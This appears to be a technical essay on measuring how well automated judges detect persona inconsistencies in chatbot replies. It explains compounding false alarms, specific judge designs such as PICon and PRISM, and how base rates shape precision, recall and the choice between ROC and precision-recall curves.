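A judge that compares a reply with several sentences, and flags it if any pair looks like a contradiction, has a new chance to raise a false alarm with each pair. Let *f* be the false-alarm rate for one pair and *m* the number of pairs. A consistent reply passes one comparison with probability 1 − *f*. If the pairs are independent, it passes all of them with probability (1 − *f*)ᵐ, so the false-alarm rate for the whole reply is

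1 − (1 − *f*)ᵐ.

If a judge compares a reply with each of five persona sentences and flags the reply when any pair seems contradictory, its errors add up across pairs. With a false-positive rate of 2% per pair and independent errors, it wrongly flags 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, of consistent replies. If it also compares the reply with ten earlier lines, there are 15 pairs and the rate rises to 26%.

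| False-alarm rate per pair | 5 pairs | 15 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 14.0% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 26.1% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 53.7% |

The hypothetical judge raises a false alarm on 5% of consistent replies. If it compared five independent pairs per reply, its false-alarm rate per pair could be no higher than about 1%, or about 0.3% with 15 pairs.

In a long conversation, this build-up can make a speaker who never contradicts itself seem to become less consistent. Abdulhai and colleagues' line-to-line score compares each line with every earlier line by the same speaker and counts the line as inconsistent if any pair is flagged. If pairs were independent and each had a 2% chance of a false alarm, a consistent speaker's second line would have a 2% chance of being flagged, and its twentieth a 32% chance.

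Checking extra pairs also raises recall slightly. Suppose one of five persona sentences conflicts with the reply, and the judge has a 60% chance of detecting that conflict and a 2% chance of mistakenly flagging each of the other four pairs. The chance that it flags the reply for any reason is 1 − 0.40 × 0.98⁴, or 63%. In the additional 3% of cases, the judge reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. The same gap between verdict and reason appears in DECODE, where the line-by-line judge classified 93.2% of the human-written cases correctly, but only 80.9% when it also had to identify exactly which earlier lines were involved.

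Real pairs are not independent, because they all contain the same reply. If its wording causes errors, several pairs may produce false alarms together, but the reply is still flagged only once. Suppose that all the false alarms come from one consistent reply in ten, and that the judge wrongly flags 20% of the pairs containing such a reply. The average is still 2% per pair, but with five pairs per reply, the judge wrongly flags 0.1 × (1 − 0.8⁵), or 6.7%, of consistent replies instead of 9.6%.

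The false-alarm rate per reply would be 2% if false alarms on different pairs always coincided and 10% if they never did. The result for independent pairs is close to this worst case, and a real judge probably does somewhat better. Because the rate per pair doesn't determine the rate per reply, researchers should measure false alarms on whole replies with personas of realistic length.

### Asking a language model

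A prompted language model can read the whole persona at once, so it can combine several facts and does not need a separate verdict for every sentence. The simplest prompts, like the one Abdulhai and colleagues used to check Ethan's lines, ask for a yes or no, and others ask for a grade.

Li and colleagues tested a typical scoring prompt. The judge receives the persona, the dialogue and the reply, and scores the reply from 1 (clearly inconsistent) to 5 (clearly consistent). A score of 3 means "mixed, borderline, or genuinely uncertain". To turn scores into verdicts, a developer might flag every reply that scores 1 or 2 as inconsistent. Flagging the 3s as well would raise recall but lower specificity.

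One variant of the prompt has the judge briefly consider the reply's purpose, attitude toward the other speaker and style before scoring, though it still outputs only a number. In the hardest of the three test sets, judges had to distinguish a reply that suits a given personality from replies that suit a similar one. With this variant, the share of cases in which the right reply scored highest rose from 3.9% to 18.1% for Llama 3.1 and from 44.6% to 46.6% for GPT-5.4, but fell from 36.5% to 28.4% for Qwen2.5. Results also changed when a seven-point scale replaced the five-point one. A developer who changes the model or the scale should therefore test the judge again.

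Two models can also respond very differently to the same error. *S²-MAS* (2026) describes a test in which researchers introduced known errors into personas generated from survey data and checked whether a judge lowered its score by at least one point. When the error was an omission, a judge based on GLM did so in all 24 cases, and one based on DeepSeek did so in only 2. Average scores on the unaltered personas would hardly have revealed this difference, since few of them contained serious errors, and human raters gave them a mean score of 4.57 out of 5.

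In *PersonaEval*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) question whether language models understand characters well enough to judge them, arguing that a judge cannot assess a portrayal unless it can recognise the character. They gave models two-turn exchanges from novels, screenplays and educational videos, named the first speaker, and asked the models to choose the second speaker (or, for the videos, the intended audience) from four or five profiles. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time and most others scored between 40% and 60%, while people scored 90.8%. Models trained to reason did better than others, but further training on role-play data did not help and sometimes made results worse.

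These figures understate how well models do on ordinary dialogue. For the novels and screenplays, Zhou and colleagues chose wrong answers whose profiles resembled the right one. They also discarded very short lines and every case where the model Qwen-max gave the right answer more than 50% confidence. This left 28,565 of over 110,000 cases. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

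A persona judge also usually has an easier task, because the developer gives it the speaker's persona. It can detect the contradiction between Wisconsin and the Pacific Northwest without having to pick Ethan out from three similar men. Recognising a character matters more when the persona describes a personality or way of speaking, because the judge then has to assess whether a reply sounds like that person.

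### Splitting the verdict into narrower questions

A single score for a long reply can average out its errors. *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a persona who is "neither extrovert nor introvert". In one essay about their day, the writer does some work, talks to a few people and reads. In another, the writer loves brainstorming with friends and then suddenly wants to be alone. Both essays are neutral on average, so they get the same overall score.

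Their alternative, called atomic-level scoring, has four steps:

1. A program splits the text into sentences.
2. GPT-4o gives each sentence a score from 1 to 5 for the trait in question, such as extraversion.
3. The researchers exclude sentences that reveal nothing about the trait, such as "What a whirlwind few weeks it's been!"
4. They divide the scale into three equal bands (low, neutral and high) and calculate the share of sentences in the band that matches the persona.

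The calm essay scores 1 on this measure and the changeable one scores 0.

The method is better suited to a persona who should show a trait all the time. Someone who is neither an extrovert nor an introvert may well enjoy company in the morning and avoid it in the evening, and the method would treat this normal variation as a series of errors. The choice of method made little difference for most personas and models, because the sentence-level and whole-text accuracy scores correlated at 0.91.

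To check GPT-4o's scores, Shin and colleagues showed six people 250 pairs of sentences and asked which sentence in each pair expressed more of the trait. The rank correlation between their answers and GPT-4o's scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.76 across the five traits (1 is perfect agreement). This supports the order in which GPT-4o ranks sentences, but it doesn't test the boundaries between the bands, which decide whether a sentence counts as an error. The study therefore gives no figure for recall or specificity.

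A judge can also check each part of the persona separately. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) simulates people who use AI agents to operate a web browser. Its judge, GPT-5.6-terra, rates each of 11 parts of a user's profile as clearly expressed, weakly expressed, not expressed or contradicted. In 168 of the 329 contradictions it found, the profile described an expert who wants every detail, but the user asked for a brief answer. If the developer decided that an expert may sometimes want a short answer, more than half of the contradictions would disappear. A single overall score would not have shown how many contradictions depend on that decision.

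#### Asking the speaker more questions

The judges described so far work with whatever the speaker says. PICon, which Kim and colleagues used to compare persona-playing programs with people, questions the speaker to find contradictions, without seeing the persona. One language model, GPT-5, asks ten questions about things like age, work and family, then 40 follow-up questions. A second model extracts claims about the outside world, and GPT-5 looks them up on the web. At the end, GPT-5 repeats the first ten questions.

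Gemini 2.5 Flash then judges the transcript in three ways. It compares each answer with everything the speaker said before, so it can find conflicts among three or more statements. It also checks whether the web evidence refutes the speaker's claims, as when one persona gave the address of a tour company website that did not exist. Finally, it compares the answers to the repeated questions, where one speaker's year of birth had changed from 1999 to 1944.

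Five annotators labelled 200 answers from four transcripts to test the judge. Kim and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa suited to rare categories. Agreement was 0.829 between Gemini 2.5 Flash and the annotators, and 0.885 among the annotators. The other 12 models scored between 0.481 and 0.808, including 0.681 for the newer Gemini 3 Flash. Because Kim and colleagues picked the best of the 13 models on the same 200 answers they used to report its agreement, 0.829 is probably a little too high.

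The judge made at least one kind of systematic error. When it compared answers to repeated questions, it counted replies like "I already answered that" as inconsistent, which lowered the human participants' score. PICon's design also has a major limitation. If Ethan consistently claimed that he grew up in the Pacific Northwest, PICon would not detect that this contradicts his persona, because his answers would agree with each other.

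#### Judging behaviour instead of facts

PRISM, the method that Li and colleagues propose, is meant for personas that describe a personality. It does not ask the judge whether a reply fits the persona. Instead, the judge chooses among three descriptions of the reply, once for each of three aspects: what the reply tries to do, its attitude to the other speaker and its style. If the persona is highly agreeable, the options for attitude are roughly these:

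- A: warm and accommodating
- B: flat, mixed or hard to read
- C: blunt and less accommodating

A program shows the options in random order. It uses the probability that the judge model assigns to each option, not the model's written answer. PRISM's score is the average probability of option A over the three aspects. If the probabilities are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the reply scores 0.5. The method needs these probabilities, which developers can get from open models but often not from closed ones.

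Li and colleagues built three test sets. In the easy set, they made inconsistent cases by replacing the persona with its opposite, so that a reply written for an open-minded speaker was paired with a close-minded one. In the hard set, they used replies or personas with a different trait. They built the role-play set from multiple-choice questions about characters such as Pinocchio. In the table, AUC is the probability that a random consistent case scores higher than a random inconsistent one. "Right one first" is the share of cases in which the consistent option scored strictly higher than all its alternatives.

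| Test set and measure | Qwen2.5, 1-to-5 score | Qwen2.5, PRISM | GPT-5.4, 1-to-5 score | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, AUC | 86.1% | 96.3% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Hard, AUC | 68.6% | 76.0% | 78.0% | 87.8% |
| Role-play, AUC | 83.3% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.8% |
| Easy, right one first | 77.8% | 97.6% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| Hard, right one first | 36.5% | 68.2% | 44.6% | 75.0% |
| Role-play, right one first | 49.3% | 78.8% | 69.0% | 87.0% |

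PRISM improved Qwen2.5 on every row, but its advantage over GPT-5.4 depends on the measure. Whole-number scores from 1 to 5 often tie, and the second measure counts a tie as a failure. On the easy set, GPT-5.4 scored the right reply higher in 97% of cases and tied in the other 3%, so it never preferred the wrong one. PRISM hardly ever ties, and it preferred the wrong reply in 2.4% of cases. AUC counts a tie as half correct and compares cases with different personas, so it is more informative about a judge that applies the same cut-off to every reply. GPT-5.4 with an ordinary prompt had a higher AUC than PRISM on all three sets. PRISM is therefore most useful to developers who need an open model or want to pick the best of several replies.

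Human scores on the hard set are lower partly because some of its labels are debatable. In one case, a friend congratulates the speaker, who is meant to be highly agreeable, on finishing a book. In the reply labelled inconsistent, the speaker offers to take the friend out for dinner and drinks as a thank-you. The researchers took this reply from an extroverted speaker, but an agreeable one could easily say the same. The human scores come from three annotators and only 50 groups of cases per set.

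In a second study, annotators marked which of the three aspects were wrong in 450 replies. PRISM, using Llama 3.1, gave its lowest score to one of the marked aspects in 63% to 75% of cases, depending on the test set. Its explanations can therefore hint at where a reply went wrong, but they are mistaken too often to be relied on as a diagnosis.

#### Comparing whole sets of conversations

Bao, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *EVAL4SIM*, object that prompted judges are sensitive to the wording of the prompt and show little about how simulated conversations differ from human ones. Their method compares simulated conversations with the human ones in PersonaChat. It measures how easily a search program can match a persona to its conversation, how recognisable each speaker's writing style is, and how often neighbouring lines entail or contradict each other. A simulation loses points for scoring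 above the human level as well as below it, so a chatbot gains nothing by reciting its persona. In all ten simulated datasets they tested, neighbouring lines entailed each other more often than in human chats. But these scores describe a whole set of conversations, so a developer can't use them to find which replies to fix.

### Where each design goes wrong

Many of these errors follow from the way a judge works, and researchers have measured the size of only a few.

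| Design | Known error | What it lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Reply compared with each persona sentence | Cannot detect a conflict that involves two persona facts together | Recall |
| | False alarms accumulate as the persona gets longer | Specificity |
| Reply compared with each earlier line | Ignores the other speaker's questions | Both |
| | False alarms accumulate as the conversation gets longer | Specificity |
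| Classifier that reads the whole dialogue | Reacts to wording typical of deliberately written contradictions | Both |
| Prompted model with a single score | Gives high scores to plausible replies that are slightly out of character | Recall |
| Atomic-level scoring | Excludes sentences that it cannot score and misses conflicts within a sentence | Recall |
| | Can treat normal variation as an error | Specificity |
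| PICon | Does not see the persona, so a wrong fact that the speaker repeats goes undetected | Recall |
| | Counts some refusals to repeat an answer as inconsistent | Specificity |
| PRISM | Does not check facts, so a wrong home town in the right tone can pass | Recall |
| | Gives lower scores to bland replies, even if they conflict with nothing | Specificity |

Since the designs fail in different ways, a developer might combine two judges. Suppose that both have a recall of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95, and that their errors are independent. If a flag from either one is enough, recall rises to 1 − 0.40², or 0.84, but the false-alarm rate nearly doubles, from 5% to 9.75%. If both must flag a reply, the false-alarm rate drops to 0.25% and recall to 0.36. Two judges based on similar language models probably share many of their errors, so combining them would change recall and the false-alarm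 rate less.

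## Why precision and recall separate when inconsistency is rare

The invented judge flags 60% of inconsistent replies and 5% of consistent ones. On the evenly split set, 92% of its flags were correct. If only one reply in a hundred is inconsistent, its error rates stay the same, but nearly nine in ten of its flags are false alarms because there are far more consistent replies for it to flag by mistake.

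### Calculating precision from the base rate

Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate. A share *b* of all replies is inconsistent and the judge flags a share *r* of those, so true flags make up *b* × *r* of all replies. The other 1 − *b* are consistent and the judge flags a share *f* of them, so false alarms make up (1 − *b*) × *f*. Precision is the true flags divided by all flags:

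precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

This is a form of Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of a flag given an inconsistent reply (recall) into the probability of an inconsistent reply given a flag (precision). The base rate affects precision but not recall, because recall is calculated only from the inconsistent replies. The table applies the formula to the invented judge and 10,000 replies.

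| Base rate | Inconsistent replies | True flags | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,200 | 400 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 600 | 450 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 500 | 300 | 475 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 495 | 0.11 | 0.60 |

From the first row to the last, true flags fall by a factor of 50, from 3,000 to 60. False alarms nearly double, because the number of consistent replies rises from 5,000 to 9,900.

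The invented judge is 12 times as likely to flag an inconsistent reply as a consistent one (0.60 / 0.05), so a flag multiplies the odds of inconsistency by 12. At a base rate of 1%, a flag raises the odds from 1:99 to 12:99, or 12 correct flags for every 99 false alarms. Correct flags and false alarms are equally common at a base rate of about 7.7%, where the odds start at 1:12, and below that rate most of this judge's flags are wrong.

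Some real judges do worse. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests how well language models check whether bibliography entries are genuine. If 2% of entries were bad, only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags would be correct, twice the base rate. Two DeepSeek models detected at least 89% of the bad entries, but their precision at that base rate would be below 3%. Tools with a higher ratio of recall to false-alarm rate have higher precision at every base rate. A test on an evenly split set can therefore identify the most precise tool, but it doesn't show whether that tool's flags are worth reading when bad entries are rare.

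### Why the false-alarm rate matters most

A developer who wants a particular precision can solve the formula for the false-alarm rate. With *p* as the desired precision,

*f* = *b* × *r* × (1 − *p*) / ((1 − *b*) × *p*).

To reach a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.80 when 5% of replies are inconsistent, a judge can wrongly flag at most 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.20 / (0.95 × 0.80), or about 1%, of consistent replies. At a base rate of 1%, the limit is 0.2%. If the judge compares each reply with five persona sentences, even the 1% limit per reply allows a false-positive rate of only about 0.2% per comparison.

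Better recall does little to improve precision. If the invented judge caught every contradiction but kept its false-alarm rate of 5%, its precision at a base rate of 5% would rise from 0.39 to only 0.51. Halving the false-alarm rate and leaving recall at 0.60 would raise precision to 0.56.

Requiring two judges to agree before flagging a reply can reduce false alarms. With two independent judges like the invented one, precision at a base rate of 1% would rise from 0.11 to 0.59, but recall would fall to 0.36. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes a similar arrangement at MagicSchool, an educational AI company that runs 21 automated judges. For critical cases, it uses a panel that stops as soon as one judge passes the output, so most traffic needs few verdicts beyond the first. The company found that once real failures had become rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate produced enough false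 flags to outnumber them and overwhelm reviewers.

### Psychological tests and computer intruders

Meehl and Rosen (1955) discussed this problem in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, which concerns tests that sort patients into diagnostic groups. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, they had noticed that colleagues confused how often patients with a diagnosis show a certain sign with how often patients with the sign have the diagnosis. Later experiments found the same confusion in judgments about hypothetical cases. People made some use of base rates when the experimenter supplied them, but irrelevant base rates also influenced their judgments.

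Meehl and Rosen proposed the demanding standard that a test must produce more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. At a base rate of 5%, the invented judge makes 675 errors in 10,000 replies (200 misses and 475 false alarms), while a judge that never flagged anything would make 500. By this standard, the invented judge is useful only above a base rate of 7.7%, where more than half of its flags are correct. However, the standard counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and a developer may have good reasons to disagree.

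Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a 1999 conference paper that became a journal article in 2000, applies the same argument to computer security. Its example is a small hypothetical network with one security officer. The computers log a million records a day, and two attacks a day leave traces in about ten records each, so the base rate is 20 in a million.

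| Share of attack records detected | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | about 2% |

Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detection system is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks. He also argued that developers should compare the number of false alarms with the number of attacks they expect, because even a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 can produce many false alarms when there is a lot of harmless traffic. In the published results he examined, several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than his requirement, though a few came close to meeting it.

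He also worried that security officers would stop trusting the alarms. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most would lose trust in an alarm by the time half of its warnings were false. Applying this result to security officers was an extrapolation, since no one had run such experiments in computer security.

High precision is easier to reach in persona judging, because a base rate of 1% is 500 times Axelsson's. A judge with a recall of 0.70 could reach the same 58% precision with a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%, which is still only a tenth of the invented judge's rate.

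Axelsson also noted that the absence of an alarm is almost always correct when attacks are rare. The same is true of a judge's passes when inconsistency is rare. At a base rate of 1%, 99.6% of the replies that the invented judge passes are consistent, compared with 99% of all replies.

### Lenient judges, strict judges and thresholds

Even when the base rate is low, a judge that flags only the most blatant contradictions can have high precision, but with very low recall. The table compares such a judge with the invented one and with a strict judge, for 10,000 replies at a base rate of 5%.

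| Judge | Recall | Specificity | True flags | Misses | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.20 | 0.999 | 100 | 400 | about 10 | 0.91 |
| Invented | 0.60 | 0.95 | 300 | 200 | 475 | 0.39 |
| Strict | 0.95 | 0.80 | 475 | 25 | 1,900 | 0.20 |

A developer who looked only at precision would choose the lenient judge, which misses four-fifths of the contradictions. The strict judge would be chosen on recall alone, even though four in five of its flags are wrong.

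*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar choice between two real judges at Meta. On 1,000 responses, 83 of which violated a policy, one judge had a recall of 0.76 and a precision of 0.32, and the other had a recall of 0.57 and a precision of 0.41. If only 1% of responses were violations and each judge's error rates stayed the same, the precisions would fall to about 0.05 and 0.07. The second judge would still be more precise, but nearly all of its flags would be wrong.

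In another comparison by Collot and colleagues, a judge flagged 40 of 200 bad responses and none of 800 good ones, which gives it a precision of 1.00. It could still raise false alarms on other responses. A judge with a false-alarm rate of just under 0.4% would have about a 5% chance of raising none in 800 good responses, and with the same recall, its precision at a base rate of 1% would be only about 0.35.

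Some language models are lenient by default. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that 60–65% of the errors made by its three best small judges came from accepting wrong answers. It calls these false positives, but under the convention used here they are misses. The mix of errors also depends on the base rate. Misses make up 89% of the invented judge's errors on an evenly split set and 7% at a base rate of 1%, so a developer who sees mostly misses in a test shouldn't assume the judge will be too lenient in use.

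The three judges in the table could be one judge with three thresholds. Suppose it grades replies from 1 (clearly inconsistent) to 5 (clearly consistent). Flagging only the 1s might give the lenient judge's figures, flagging the 2s as well might give the invented judge's, and adding the 3s might give the strict judge's. Each step catches more contradictions, but a smaller share of the new flags are correct. About 30% of the replies graded 2 are inconsistent (200 of 665), compared with 11% of those graded 3 (175 of 1,600).

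Collot and colleagues recommend the threshold at which recall minus the false-alarm rate is largest. Here that means flagging the 3s too, since the difference is 0.75 for the strict judge, 0.55 for the invented one and 0.20 for the lenient one. Their rule suits their purpose of comparing how often different models misbehave. But it doesn't account for the base rate, so it can be a poor guide for someone who has to read the flags.

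### ROC and precision-recall curves

Researchers often plot a judge's performance across all thresholds. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate, while a precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. Both curves use the same verdicts, but the base rate changes only the precision-recall curve.

| Replies flagged | ROC point (false-alarm rate, recall) | Precision-recall point at a 5% base rate (recall, precision) | Precision-recall point at a 1% base rate (recall, precision) |
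|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 1 | 0.001, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.91 | 0.20, 0.67 |
| Grades 1–2 | 0.05, 0.60 | 0.60, 0.39 | 0.60, 0.11 |
| Grades 1–3 | 0.20, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.20 | 0.95, 0.05 |

Li and colleagues compared judges by AUC, the area under the ROC curve. If straight lines join the three points and the corners of the plot, the area is 0.92, compared with 0.50 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. The area is this high even though most of the judge's flags are wrong at two of its three thresholds. About 85% of the area lies at false-alarm rates above 0.20, where few developers would want to run a judge if contradictions were rare.

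*The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) describes two cancer-detection algorithms whose ROC curves both looked nearly ideal. Their precision-recall curves showed that one was clearly better and that both had a lot of room for improvement. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) explains the effect with a classifier that finds 500 of 1,000 positive cases and wrongly flags 16% of the negative ones. With 1,000 negatives, it raises 160 false alarms, and 76% of its flags are correct. Increasing the negatives to 10,000 leaves the ROC point unchanged but raises the false alarms to 1,600, so only 24% of the flags are correct.

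They also re-tested five programs that search for genes of a certain type, on a set with 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates. MiRFinder had a ROC area of 0.772 but a precision-recall area of 0.106. RNAmicro had a higher ROC area (0.886) but a lower precision-recall area (0.054).

The area under a precision-recall curve is hard to interpret without the base rate. Random guessing gives an area equal to the base rate, which was 0.008 in the gene test, so MiRFinder's 0.106 was 13 times what guessing would give. On an evenly split set, 0.106 would be impossible, because even the worst possible ranking would have an area of about 0.31. *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space* (2012) shows that some combinations of precision and recall cannot occur. For example, if half of the replies are inconsistent, a judge that flags every inconsistent reply has a precision of at least 0.50, however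 many consistent replies it also flags.

Joining points on a precision-recall curve with straight lines can also overstate precision. In an example from Davis and Goadrich, with 20 positive cases and 2,000 negative ones, a classifier makes 5 correct flags and 5 false alarms at one threshold, and 10 correct flags and 30 false alarms at another. Precision falls from 0.50 to 0.25 as recall rises from 0.25 to 0.50. A straight line between these points gives a precision of 0.40 at a recall of 0.35, but the correct value is 0.32, because each additional correct flag comes with five more false alarms. In an extreme case, joining distant points this way gave an area under the curve of 0.50 instead of 0.031.

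#### Which curve suits rare classes?

Davis and Goadrich proved that one ROC curve is at least as high as another everywhere if and only if the same is true of the corresponding precision-recall curves. Two judges with equal recall on the same set correctly flag the same number of inconsistencies, so the one with the lower false-alarm rate has higher precision.

The choice matters when the curves cross. In another example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, Davis and Goadrich compare a classifier that ranks just over half of the positives near the top with one that ranks the remaining positives higher.

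| Classifier | ROC area | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks over half of the positives near the top | 0.813 | 0.514 |
| Does better on the remaining positives | 0.875 | 0.038 |

Many researchers have concluded that the precision-recall area is simply the better measure for rare classes. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that this is wrong. They start from a way of writing both areas as averages. Take the score of each inconsistent reply in turn as the threshold, and let *f* be the false-alarm rate and *q* the share of all replies flagged at that threshold. Then

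ROC area = 1 − average of *f*,

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − *b*) × average of (*f* / *q*).

Dividing by *q* gives more weight to false alarms among the most suspect replies. In the graded example at a base rate of 5%, *q* is about 0.011 if the judge flags only the 1s and 0.24 if it also flags the 2s and 3s. The same false-alarm rate therefore counts about 22 times as much at the stricter threshold. McDermott and colleagues also consider mistakes in which a consistent reply is ranked just above an inconsistent one. Correcting any of these mistakes raises the ROC area by the same amount, but correcting one near the top of the ranking raises the precision-recall area more. They conclude that the choice between the two areas should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the class is.

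The second objection concerns fairness. In a simulation with two groups whose base rates were 5% and 1%, choosing improvements by the area under the precision-recall curve mostly helped the group with the higher rate. In the more realistic version, the area under the ROC curve fell for the group with the lower rate. Results on four real datasets were mixed when the groups' base rates were similar, but the bias grew as the gap between the rates widened. A developer who chose a persona judge this way might end up with one that works best on the characters that contradict themselves most often.

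McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers claiming that the area under the precision-recall curve is better for rare classes, and 167 of them gave no citation for the claim. The others most often cited Davis and Goadrich, who recommended precision-recall curves for such data but did not say that the area under them was a better way to compare models.

The two sides largely address different questions. Saito and Rehmsmeier want readers to see how many flags will be correct, which a ROC curve alone doesn't show. McDermott and colleagues want a fair way to compare models before anyone knows how they will be used, and they recommend the ROC area for this. They also recommend it when misses do serious harm, and the precision-recall area when false alarms do serious harm and fairness between groups is not a concern.

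A developer who has already chosen a threshold needs neither area, and can calculate precision from recall, the false-alarm rate and an estimate of the base rate. Researchers often don't report precision, even though users need it. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) notes that major studies of tools for assessing defendants before trial typically report the ROC area but rarely report precision at the thresholds in use.

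### When the error rates change too

These calculations assume that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same when the base rate changes. This is true if a developer changes only the proportions of the two classes, for example by removing consistent replies at random. It is roughly true of the line-by-line judge that Nie and colleagues tested on conversations between people and chatbots. On the raw conversations, where the base rate was about 4%, the judge had 74% recall and 24% precision, which implies a false-alarm rate of just under 10%. With the same error rates, its accuracy on a balanced set would be 82%, close to the 84.7% that they measured on theirs.

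The assumption fails when the replies within a class become easier or harder to judge. Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that many diseases are a matter of degree and that tests make most of their errors on people close to the cut-off. They simulated a disease that is present when a measurement, such as blood sugar, exceeds a fixed value. When they lowered the average measurement, the disease became rarer and a larger share of the remaining cases were mild. The test missed a larger share of the cases, but it raised fewer false alarms because fewer healthy people were close to the cut-off.

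In one example, a doctor finds two reports on a test for bacterial infection. The first compared patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and found that sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. The second tested the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If 10% of the doctor's patients have an infection, a positive result is correct 78% of the time using the first report's figures and 50% using the second's. Using the correct base rate therefore removes only part of the error, because sensitivity and specificity also differed between the groups tested.

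Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues (2013), in *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, examined 23 meta-analyses of medical tests. Prevalence had a statistically significant effect on sensitivity or specificity in eight of them. Specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common, but sensitivity showed no consistent pattern.

A better dialogue model could have a similar effect on a persona judge. Suppose 500 of a chatbot's 10,000 replies are inconsistent, 300 of them bluntly and 200 subtly. The judge catches 80% of the blunt ones and 30% of the subtle ones, so its recall is (240 + 60) / 500, or 0.60. A new model produces only 100 inconsistent replies, 20 blunt and 80 subtle. The judge catches each kind at the same rate as before, but its recall falls to (16 + 24) / 100, or 0.40.

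With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the judge's precision would be 0.07 instead of the 0.11 in the first table. But the new model may also produce fewer consistent replies that look like contradictions. If the false-alarm rate fell to 3%, precision would be 0.12. The original figures would then be close for precision but 50% too high for recall.

Changing what counts as one item, or what counts as inconsistent, changes both the error rates and the base rate. So the formula cannot combine a recall measured on single sentences, or measured with KvPI's irrelevant replies counted as inconsistent, with a base rate measured under a different rule.

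The spectrum effect also weakens *HALLMARK*'s conclusion that tools rank the same at any base rate. The conclusion holds if their error rates are fixed, but one judge may lose more recall than another when only subtle contradictions remain.

### What a miss or a false alarm costs

Whether a precision of 0.11 is acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged reply. Let *p* be the probability that a reply with a particular grade is inconsistent. Flagging such replies is worthwhile if *p* times the harm of a miss exceeds (1 − *p*) times the harm of a false alarm. For the graded judge, this determines how much worse a miss must be than a false alarm before the next grade is worth flagging.

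| Base rate | Flag the 2s if a miss costs more than | Flag the 3s if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 false alarms | 0.4 false alarms |
| 5% | 2.3 false alarms | 8.1 false alarms |
| 1% | 12 false alarms | 42 false alarms |

A threshold chosen on an evenly split test set can therefore flag far too many replies once the judge is in use. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, a paper on tuberculosis, recommends that health authorities consider both missed cases and unnecessary treatment when they set a threshold, because prevalence determines how many of each occur.

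Two common uses of a judge lead to very different choices. In one, people read every flagged reply. In the other, the judge filters replies, and the chatbot replaces each flagged reply until one passes. The table assumes a base rate of 1%, one minute to read each flagged reply, and new replies that are as likely to be inconsistent as the old ones.

| Judge | Flags per 10,000 replies | Correct flags | Reading time | Inconsistent replies after filtering | Extra replies generated |
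|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 30 | 20 | 0.5 hours | 0.80% | 0.3% |
| Invented | 555 | 60 | 9.3 hours | 0.42% | 5.9% |
| Strict | 2,075 | 95 | 34.6 hours | 0.06% | 26% |

When a judge filters replies, misses matter more than false alarms, because a miss reaches the user while a false alarm only leads to another attempt. The strict judge is wrong in 95% of its flags, yet it reduces contradictions from one reply in 100 to about one in 1,600. These figures are optimistic, because a chatbot that has just contradicted its persona may well do so again in the same context, and the replies that pass will increasingly contain the kinds of contradiction that the judge misses. False alarms can also do harm if they fall mainly on replies that mention the persona, since the filter would then tend to pass replies in which the chatbot says little about itself.

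False alarms matter more when people review the flagged replies, because they use up reviewers' time and, as Axelsson feared, their trust. Even so, a judge with low precision can be better than none. To find 60 contradictions, a reviewer would have to read about 6,000 replies chosen at random, but only 555 flagged by the hypothetical judge. Reviewers may also disagree about whether checking a false alarm is wasted effort. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), experts who checked a model's false alarms usually found material that came close to breaking the rules. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* argues against sending reviewers many borderline flags and favors concentrating on serious failures that would lead to a product change.

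Suppose a chatbot in training receives a reward of 1 for each reply the judge passes and 0 for each reply it flags. With the invented judge, the average reward is 0.95 for a consistent reply and 0.40 for an inconsistent one. The difference of 0.55 is recall minus the false-alarm rate, so it doesn't depend on the base rate. A judge with low precision can therefore still reward consistency.

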